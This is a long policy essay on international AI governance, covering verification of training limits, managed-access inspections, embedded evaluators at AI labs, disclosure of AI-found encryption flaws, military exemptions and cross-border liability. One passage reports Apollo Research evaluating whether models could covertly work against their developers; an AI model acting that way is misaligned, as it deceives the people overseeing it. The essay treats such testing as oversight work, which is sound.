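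Limits on training also don't cover what happens afterwards, when a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, or can run thousands of copies at once. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the model's answers, as they could with segments of a training log. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the necessary data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, though the data might include private conversations. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside one closely guarded data centre, so that inspectors know where every copy is. These measures would work much better for large commercial services than for a stolen copy on a few dozen chips or a military data centre that inspectors may not enter.

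## How could an international agency handle secret and hazardous information?

An agency can protect most secrets by collecting only what it needs to answer an agreed question and leaving the rest on site. Nuclear and chemical inspectors already work this way, and much of their procedure would suit a data centre whose owner wants to keep its software private. Their rules help little when somebody has to decide whom to tell about a discovery that endangers people everywhere, such as a way to break common encryption.

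### What needs protecting

"Sensitive information" can mean several things, and a leak does different damage in each case:

- Trade secrets and model weights: a leak costs the owner money and helps competitors. Weights are worse to lose than most trade secrets, because a thief with enough chips can run the model and nobody can recall the copy.
- State secrets, such as which data centres serve an intelligence agency: a leak weakens one government against others, so its rivals have a motive to place spies among the inspectors.
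- Findings that are dangerous in themselves, such as a recipe for a pathogen or an attack on encryption: a leak can harm people who have no connection with the owner.

A company can agree to reveal its own trade secret, but it cannot consent to the release of a hazardous finding on behalf of everyone the finding might harm. Keeping the finding secret may harm those people too, because they cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. Some information belongs in more than one group. For example, the weights of a model that is very good at cyberattacks are valuable property, and they could also be used in attacks.

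### How inspectors keep secrets today

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. The agency's standard safeguards agreement also limits what they learn. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum they need, and if a government regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors study the drawings on the government's premises and leave them there. A government can also refuse to accept a particular inspector.

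The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, classifies the information it receives and shows it only to staff who need it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If an employee leaks information, the Director-General investigates, can punish them and can waive their immunity so that a national court may hear the case. The annex exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. Chemical companies have tolerated this exemption, but the owner of an AI model that cost billions of dollars to train might not.

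An agency's secrecy rules work badly when its inspectors answer to someone else. The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. That year the Security Council replaced the commission with one that employed its inspectors directly.

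Concern about protecting secrets can also prevent inspections from being set up at all. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. They expect governments to accept openness about AI roughly in proportion to the danger they see.

### Managed access, step by step

Managed access lets inspectors answer an agreed question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this in challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice at another member's site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. No member had requested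 a challenge inspection by 2025, so these rules have never been used in a real dispute between rivals. The IAEA has a similar rule for its wider inspections.

Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs, and one government suspects that a hall with 8,000 declared chips has been working as part of a larger, undeclared cluster. An inspection could go as follows:

1. Agree on the question. Both governments accept a written version, and inspectors may collect only what bears on it.
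2. Preserve the evidence. The operator stops deleting logs before it covers anything up. Inspectors watch the doors and the outgoing network cables, since an engineer could erase a log from another city.
3. Shield the rest. The operator turns off screens, hides customers' names and locks rooms that contain no chips. Host officials escort the team, as a special US agency did for Russian inspectors under the START missile treaties.
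4. Count the chips. Inspectors choose racks at random, compare serial numbers with the declaration and trace the cables that leave the hall.
5. Check the work. A computer that both sides have examined compares the activity logs with the declared jobs and displays only "consistent" or "inconsistent". It never leaves the building.
6. Settle doubts. If the result is "inconsistent", or the host refuses to open a room, it has to offer something else. For example, a single inspector might enter the room alone, or an engineer might open one file while an inspector watches.
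7. Clear the notes. Both sides read them before the team leaves. The host can strike out unrelated secrets but cannot change the conclusion. The report also lists what the inspectors were unable to see.

Existing methods are enough for counting chips and tracing cables. Comparing the logs will be much harder, even once the equipment is ready, because evidence is harder to separate from secrets in AI than in chemistry. A chemical test can detect a nerve agent without revealing how the factory makes its legal products. In a data centre, the best evidence of what a developer did is the training code and data, which are also what the developer most wants to keep secret.

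A cloud company may run jobs for hundreds of customers in one data hall, under contracts that promise each of them confidentiality. Some of these customers may be foreign governments. National law would have to require the company to admit inspectors despite those contracts.

### Keeping secrets at home

Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal needs less access of this kind, because the international body would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. A national regulator would examine the developer's models and records, so no foreign inspector would need to see a model's code. International auditors would examine the regulator, and could do much of this by reading its laws, checking that it has enough skilled staff and reviewing a sample of case files with the technical details removed.

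Relying on a national regulator only works if the regulator is competent and honest. The US aviation authority had long been among the most respected in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and an audit of its general procedures could easily have missed the fault behind the crashes. With AI, the government may also want the violation to happen. If a training run is a national project, the regulator may be helping to hide it, and foreign auditors would see only the files the regulator chose to prepare.

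Certification suits rules that a government wants its own companies to follow, such as safety tests before release, but it is a poor way to check compliance with limits that the government itself might want to break.

### Releasing only a yes or no

Automated checks could expose less secret information than human inspections while giving an agency more evidence than a regulator's files. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium from nuclear weapons behind an "information barrier" and show the inspector only a green or red light. The IAEA never used the method to verify the removal of weapons material.

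The main difficulty is getting both sides to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly records more than it shows, and the inspector worries that it shows a green light whatever it measures. Both can examine it beforehand, but once it has measured something secret, the host will not let the inspector take it apart. The two sides can instead build several identical devices, choose one at random to use, and take apart another.

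For AI models, Scher and Thiergart discuss a sealed area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's sensitive data from the other. One government could then test another's model for dangerous abilities without getting a copy, but it would still have to confirm that the model it tested was the one in use. Tampering is a risk here too. Scher and Thiergart also consider the science of testing models too young to answer many of the important questions.

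Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2<sup>20</sup>), so an agency would have to fix the number and wording of the questions. A "no" without further detail is also a poor basis for an accusation, because the host has nothing specific to rebut.

| Design | Who sees the secrets | Main weakness | Most suitable for |
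|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection with managed access | A few inspectors, on site | Evidence and secrets overlap | Limits between rivals |
| Certification of jurisdictions | The national regulator | The regulator may be weak or complicit | Civilian safety rules |
| Automated yes-or-no checks | No person on the other side | Both sides must trust the device | Narrow questions, once the equipment is ready |

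An agency could rely on certification for most companies, inspect only the largest data centres, and replace parts of those inspections with automated checks as the checks become reliable.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, faced some of these problems in autumn 2026. They lack an inspector's legal powers because companies admit them voluntarily. But like inspectors, they see confidential material and have to tell outsiders something useful about it.

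A pilot earlier in the year had shown that one organisation could do this for several competitors. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

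In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the agreement covers six researchers. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in big banks.

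In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which has four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.

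| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
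| What evaluators may say about it | Whether they think each redaction was justified | How it affects their conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Redaction can still remove most of the important evidence from a published assessment. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The assessment says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

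Readers still learned something they could not have got from the company's public report. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider who can compare the private and public versions can catch public wording that is less informative than it could be, although readers then have to trust the outsider.

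Critics found OpenAI's terms too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff who aren't pre-approved. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

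An international agency could not accept that rule on interviews, because the government under suspicion would control the testimony against it. Other parts of these agreements are worth copying. Anthropic's list of redaction categories, fixed before anyone knows the findings, makes it harder to hide bad news than a general right to remove non-public information would. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one oversight body will see them in full.

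A similar committee under a treaty would include rival governments, and its papers would probably leak. The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going to its 35-member Board of Governors. An AI agency would do better to leave the raw evidence on site, as the IAEA does with sensitive drawings, and give its board the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and a description of what was left out.

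Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that standards have yet to develop. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that none exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole, but if an inspector found a forbidden training run, it would give the developer time to finish the run.

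### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those newer methods use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

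Anthropic and OpenAI reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld the methods and exact discovery dates, and moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed such work because public attacks on new methods give people more confidence in those that survive, and the world was then choosing its next generation of encryption.

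The December findings matter to every state that uses the affected encryption, but the US government learned of them first. The companies' assurance covers only NIST's post-quantum standards, not China's and Russia's national encryption standards. Foreign governments also cannot tell how long American officials have had the details. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects US communications and intercepts foreign ones. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that it has exploited the flaws, but other governments cannot check.

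The vague warning also caused trouble in the United States. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the conflicting messages rattled markets. Bitcoin's owners could not find out whether the mathematics behind its signatures was affected.

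### Who should be told?

People who find an ordinary software flaw usually report it to the company that made the software, since it can write a patch. OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also allows OpenAI to inform emergency response teams and other bodies inside and outside the United States, with no fixed date for publication. If the flaw is in a mathematical method, there is no owner to patch it, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years.

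The more people an agency tells about a hazardous method, the more likely it is to leak. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the method in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten recipients and about 86% with 193 governments. Governments might also use the method themselves. But telling only one government is risky too. The NSA reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years. After hackers published its tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017, other attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

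Secrecy also gives less protection if others can soon make the same discovery. IBM's researchers knew of an important code-breaking technique in the 1970s but kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics published it only around 1990. In 2026 two AI companies separately found weaknesses within months. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune that December for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

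Goldwasser's argument about preparation is strong. If rivals need one year to find a flaw and hospitals need three to replace their encryption, a government that keeps the flaw secret leaves the hospitals exposed for two years. The argument is weaker if the leading companies are several years ahead, because a pause might then give most users time to switch. The size of their lead is very uncertain, so it would be unwise to count on secrecy.

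A warning does not have to include the method, though. Most governments only need to know which systems are at risk, what to replace them with and by when. An agency could organise this in four stages:

1. The company gives the agency a digital fingerprint of its findings on the day it makes them. The fingerprint reveals nothing, but later proves what the company knew and when.
2. The agency confirms the attack by creating test keys and asking the company to break them. This shows that the attack works without showing how.
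3. The agency warns all governments at the same hour, naming the affected systems and safe replacements.
4. The company publishes the method once critical systems have moved to new encryption, or earlier if attackers are already using it.

The test would be convincing only if the attack were practical. If the flaw made breaking a full-length key easier but still nearly impossible, the company could break only shortened keys, and experts would have to judge what that meant for full-length ones. The test also could not show that the replacements were safe. Cryptographers would have to study the attack method to establish that, and the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese experts do so while its own systems were still vulnerable.

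Naming the affected systems would give attackers a hint, but it would probably be of little use, because most of the internet's public-key encryption relies on two families of mathematical problems and attackers would look at both anyway. If the agency instead learned of a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous, and no vaccine or treatment existed, a general warning would give most governments little to act on. Even a brief description might help someone trying to make the pathogen. The agency should then tell only the few laboratories that could work on a defence.

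## Would the rules bind militaries?

The rules would probably not bind militaries if a new AI agency copied its scope from the institutions that scholars cite most often. The aviation treaty covers only civil aircraft, nuclear inspectors have no right to monitor uranium inside a submarine, and the first international rules on AI leave out defence. Inspectors can enter military sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and arms agreements between Washington and Moscow allowed such inspections for decades. But the governments that signed those treaties were ready to give up or cap the weapons, and no major power has yet decided to do that with military AI.

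### Civil aircraft and peaceful atoms

Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), the treaty that founded ICAO, limits the treaty to civil aircraft. Aircraft used in military, customs and police services count as "state aircraft". They need permission to enter another country's airspace, and governments that write rules for them must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". The convention does not otherwise regulate how an air force trains its pilots or maintains its bombers.

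Whether an aircraft counts as a state aircraft depends on its use. An airliner that carries tourists one day may become a state aircraft the next, when an air force charters it to move troops. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* records a complaint from the international pilots' federation that governments did not apply Article 3 uniformly, which could cause difficulties for crews flying military, police or customs missions in airliner-type operations.

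The nuclear exemption is narrower and comes with a procedure. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. Each country accepts safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". Paragraph 14 covers material that a country wants to use for a military purpose other than a bomb, such as fuel for a submarine reactor:

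1. The country tells the agency about the activity. It confirms that no earlier promise reserves the material for peaceful use and that the material will not go into weapons.
2. The country and the agency agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
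4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency must agree "as promptly as possible", and only on procedural points. It may not judge the military activity or ask for classified information about it. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) traces this to the original negotiations. The Director General had proposed that the agency's Board approve every arrangement. Governments objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not forbid such uses, so no country should be able to block another's arrangement because it disliked the purpose.

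When Mayhew wrote, no country had used paragraph 14. Australia, Brazil and South Korea now all want nuclear-powered submarines. Australia was still negotiating its arrangement in June 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). South Korea told the IAEA in September that it wanted to begin talks on its own arrangement (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026).

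Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the three nuclear submarine programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its inspections, and that they involve thousands of kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. A circular distributed by the IAEA records the objection that Australia's plan, a joint project with Britain and the United States, would transfer weapons-grade uranium on a large scale outside safeguards. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, replies that the drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the agency will still be able to do its job throughout the submarines' lives. Both sides have reason to contest the details because, as Mayhew points out, the first arrangement will set the standard for later ones.

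Paragraph 14 suspends inspection, but the ban on making weapons continues. An AI treaty could likewise close a military data centre to inspectors but still bind it to the limit on training. Rivals would then have to trust that it was complying, or rely on their own intelligence services.

### The five nuclear-weapon states

The NPT requires all its members except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to accept inspections. These five have instead made "voluntary offer agreements", under which each government lists facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA applies safeguards at some of them. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by the British nuclear regulator ONR, the purpose was to address concerns that inspections might put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

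These agreements leave national security to each government. The American one covers all facilities except those with "direct national security significance", a phrase quoted by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Britain can withdraw a facility or material from its agreement for security reasons.

An "IAEA for AI" with the same rules as the IAEA would have the right to inspect data centres in Brazil or South Korea, but would need an invitation to inspect those in the United States and China. That would be a serious defect, because the leading developers are in those two countries.

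Some AI proposals copy the IAEA's language without solving this problem. LawAI's review describes a proposal by Nindler for an enforcement agency that would ensure that nobody used its assistance "to further any military purpose". The phrase comes from the IAEA's Statute, where it applies to material, equipment and services that the IAEA supplies. An army that trained a model on its own chips would not need the new agency's assistance, so the rule would not apply to it.

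### Defence exclusions in AI law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. According to *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), legislators exempted these systems because the EU treaties leave national security to member states and because they considered public international law the more suitable framework for military matters.

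The recital also limits the exclusion. If someone puts a military system to civilian or police use, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. The exclusion depends largely on the word "exclusively", so a company cannot avoid the Act just by selling a system to a defence ministry.

The Act still does not define a military purpose. ECNL (2022), a European organisation that works on civil-society law, noticed this gap in an early draft and found no definition in the treaty provisions the draft cited. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, to which the Act does apply. A system that searches camera footage for suspected terrorists could plausibly count as either.

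The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries outside Europe, including the United States, Israel and Japan, took part in the drafting as observers (Opinio Juris, *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, 2024). The treaty excludes defence, in line with the Council's 1949 Statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work (European Commission, 2025).

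Members also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. SecurityWeek objects that in tense times a government can call almost anything a matter of national security.

The UN's new scientific panel has a similar limit, because the General Assembly restricted it to the non-military domain. For example, it can assess how well a model finds software flaws, but not what an armed force does with the model.

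| Rules | What they exclude | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation convention | Aircraft in military, customs and police service | Permission to enter foreign airspace; due regard for civil aircraft |
| Standard safeguards agreement | Material in non-explosive military use, from inspection | Ban on weapons; reports on quantity and composition |
| Voluntary offers of the five nuclear-weapon states | Facilities the government does not offer or later withdraws | Safeguards at facilities the agency selects |
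| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The Act itself, once someone uses the system for other purposes |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence; national security if a member chooses | Human rights law and respect for democratic institutions, in national security work |
| UN scientific panel | Military AI | Nothing from the panel |

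### Treaties that reach armed forces

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exemption of this kind. Every member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and inspectors visit army depots as well as factories. No privileged group of countries may keep its weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that governments modelled the convention's inspectorate on the IAEA, which shows that an agency can copy the IAEA's structure without copying its scope.

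Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, so the convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Armies may keep small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, for example. Each country may have at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. It must also declare any facility that makes them for military protection and open it to inspection.

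A purpose test can be hard to apply. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2024 inspectors found a common riot-control agent in samples from the front line in Ukraine. The laboratory could identify the substance, but deciding whether anyone had broken the treaty required evidence about the place and the people involved.

US–Russian agreements avoided most of this difficulty by limiting objects with almost no civilian use. Missiles, silos and heavy bombers are large, few in number and easy to recognise. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and inspectors made 328 visits in all. Unlike START I, it did not station inspectors permanently at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust may explain the change.

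Several conditions made these inspections acceptable. The weapons had lost some of their value. An American law of 1985 already required the army to destroy most of its chemical stockpile, and both nuclear arsenals were far larger than deterrence needed. The obligations were also symmetrical, so each government received the same access it granted. And in the late 1980s the Soviet leadership accepted intrusive inspections that its predecessors had refused for decades.

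The chemical treaty has 193 members, and in July 2023 its inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, and lost some of its rights as a member. Inspections under New START, by contrast, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. Six months later it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement with inspections was ready to replace it.

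A dispute over a war thus ended inspections that had little to do with that war. Russia stayed in the chemical weapons treaty throughout, which suggests that an agreement with many members may survive a dispute between two of them better than a bilateral one would. For AI, this is a reason not to rely only on an agreement between the United States and China, even if those two governments matter most.

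The conditions of the 1980s are mostly absent for AI. Armed forces expect AI to become more useful, and nobody has a surplus of advanced chips to destroy. A more encouraging similarity is that the largest training sites are few and easy to count, but unlike a missile silo, a training site looks the same whoever is using it.

### How relabelling works

Suppose a treaty requires approval for civilian training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a government wants to carry out such a run without it. The government transfers the data centre to its defence ministry, where the same engineers run the same code on the same 29,000 chips for 100 days. The ministry then gives the finished model to the company that would otherwise have trained it.

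The industry needed for such transfers already exists. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Armed forces also rent computing from commercial cloud companies, so the same rack may serve a bank and an air force on the same day. Inspectors barred from military work would need someone to tell them when it was happening, and that would usually be the government under suspicion.

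Uranium is easier to exempt for military use than AI chips are. Fuel in a submarine reactor stays there for years, and a government that wanted to use it in a bomb would have to remove it. A chip can undermine a treaty while it is still exempt, because the model it trains is a file that anyone can copy back into civilian use. An AI treaty would therefore have to track models as well as chips when they moved from military to civilian use.

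The EU's approach is a useful start, since the Act applies once a military system is put to civilian use. But that is too late to prevent some of the dangers that a limit on training is meant to address. Thieves could steal the model from the military network, or engineers could lose control of it during testing, before anyone offered it to a civilian customer.

An exemption can also weaken a treaty even when nobody abuses it. If satellites detect a new 29-megawatt data centre on an army base, a rival cannot tell whether the army is using it to plan deliveries of spare parts or to train a forbidden model. The rival may assume the worst and start a secret project. Trager and colleagues and the UN Chief Executives Board suggested that civilian-only rules are easier to negotiate, but governments that accept them for that reason should expect this suspicion to grow as the limit starts to bind.

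### Full coverage

One option is to apply the same limit to everyone, including militaries. The case for this is strongest for accidents and loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's abilities, whether soldiers or civilians trained it. Full coverage also removes the incentive to relabel civilian projects as military.

The main objection to binding militaries is secrecy. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", although they thought the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. A government that would admit inspectors to a company's data centre may refuse to let them near computers that plan military operations, even if it is allowed to shield unrelated secrets.

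Rules that cover militaries are much more realistic with a high chip limit than with a low one. The draft superintelligence agreement sets its threshold at 16 H100 chips, which is only two standard servers, so applying it to armed forces could take inspectors into command posts and onto warships. A rule for sites with 29,000 chips would affect very few military facilities, if any, and most of those would already be visible from their power use.

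### Separate military rules

Governments could instead leave armed forces out of the general treaty and negotiate rules for particular military uses. LawAI's review includes several such proposals. Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others propose marking autonomous weapons, limiting where they may operate and keeping AI out of certain nuclear operations. These rules would form an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based partly on the US-Soviet naval agreement on incidents at sea. Chesterman would ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control". Whitfield goes furthest, proposing a new authority that would focus its inspections on military AI.

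Separate rules for military AI fit the way armed forces already work. Soldiers have their own law on targets, prisoners and civilian harm, and a rule about who approves a strike makes little sense for a hospital or a bank. Separate rules also let countries make progress on military or civilian AI without first agreeing on the other. For example, two navies can agree on how their drones should signal to each other without settling how many chips either country may own.

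Such rules are hard to verify, though. An inspector can see whether a missile is in its silo, but a software update can remove a drone's need for human approval in minutes without changing anything on the outside. Separate rules on use also don't cover training, so if they were the only rules for armed forces, the defence ministry in the example could still train its model.

### A declared military allowance

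A third possibility is to give each country a fixed number of exempt chips. Inspectors would confirm their number and location, and perhaps the connections leaving the building, but would not ask what the chips were doing. Both nuclear and chemical rules contain elements of this. Paragraph 14 requires a country to report how much exempt material it has, and the chemical treaty caps the most dangerous substances at one tonne.

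Whether an allowance is safe depends on how long the exempt chips would need for a forbidden training run. Under the assumptions used for the 29,000-chip example, 2,900 chips would take about 1,000 days to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But if better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 330 days starting a year later, or about 110 days starting two years later.

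A fixed allowance would therefore soon be too large. The treaty could shrink the allowance on a schedule, or restrict the connections between exempt chips so that they could run finished models but not train large ones. The second method seems better, because a military's need for everyday computing will probably grow while the safe number of freely connected chips falls.

Governments would argue about the size of the allowance, and rivals could learn something about a country's forces from the number. A country with a large army would see equal allowances as unfair, while unequal ones would repeat the privileges of the nuclear-weapon states. Allies could also pool their chips. Ten countries with 2,900 chips each would have enough for the original run in 100 days, so the treaty would have to ban shared training and include a way to verify the ban.

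If the limit is as high as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it is probably best to cover every large site, military or not, and grant governments a small allowance, with restricted connections, for work they will not show anyone. Rules about weapons and human control could go in a separate agreement. If the limit were much lower, governments would need larger exemptions to protect ordinary military work, and those exemptions would undo more of the treaty.

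### Military AI diplomacy in 2026

Governments discuss military AI mostly in separate meetings, and researchers often treat it separately too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, for instance, reviewed 43 works but excluded others that argue for extending existing agreements or law to AI-enabled weapons. A reader of the literature on AI agencies can therefore miss much of the work on armed forces.

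In December 2024, 159 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. A second resolution a year later arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding and do not provide for inspections. Talks about autonomous weapons continue under the treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions are made by consensus, so any member can block them.

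The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. All three documents were voluntary, so the two countries' absence from the latest one is a bad sign for any more demanding agreement.

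The leaders of the United States and China have made a narrower commitment directly to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

A wider promise, covering all military uses of AI, would need more exact wording, because "human control" could mean that a commander approves every strike, or only that a commander switches on a system that then chooses its own targets for a week. The first reading would rule out some weapons that both countries are working on, while the second would change almost nothing. Without an agreed definition, each government could choose its own reading and say it had kept its word.

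## Who would compensate the victims of cross-border harm?

In most cases, nobody would be obliged to compensate the victims. At the end of 2026 no treaty required a developer, an insurer or a government to pay for harm that an AI system caused in another country. Victims would have to sue under national law or persuade their own government to press a claim. Treaties on satellites, nuclear accidents and oil spills give victims better rights, but an AI treaty that copied the international nuclear and oil limits would cover less than 4% of a $50 billion loss.

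### What victims can claim now

Take again the AI agent on rented servers that disables hospital computers abroad. To get any money, the hospital would have to:

1. identify a defendant, such as the agent's user, the model's developer or the cloud company
2. find a court that will hear a case against a foreign company
3. establish which country's law applies, often that of the place where the damage occurred
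4. prove that the defendant was at fault and that this caused the failure
5. enforce the judgment in a country where the defendant has assets

These steps are hard even in simple cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. There was one victim and one well-known company, but the claim did not go ahead. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American company owes them anything.

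The European Union tried to make the fourth step easier. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

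The EU has passed a revised directive on defective products, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or representative there. But only individuals can claim, so the hospital could not seek compensation alongside its injured patients.

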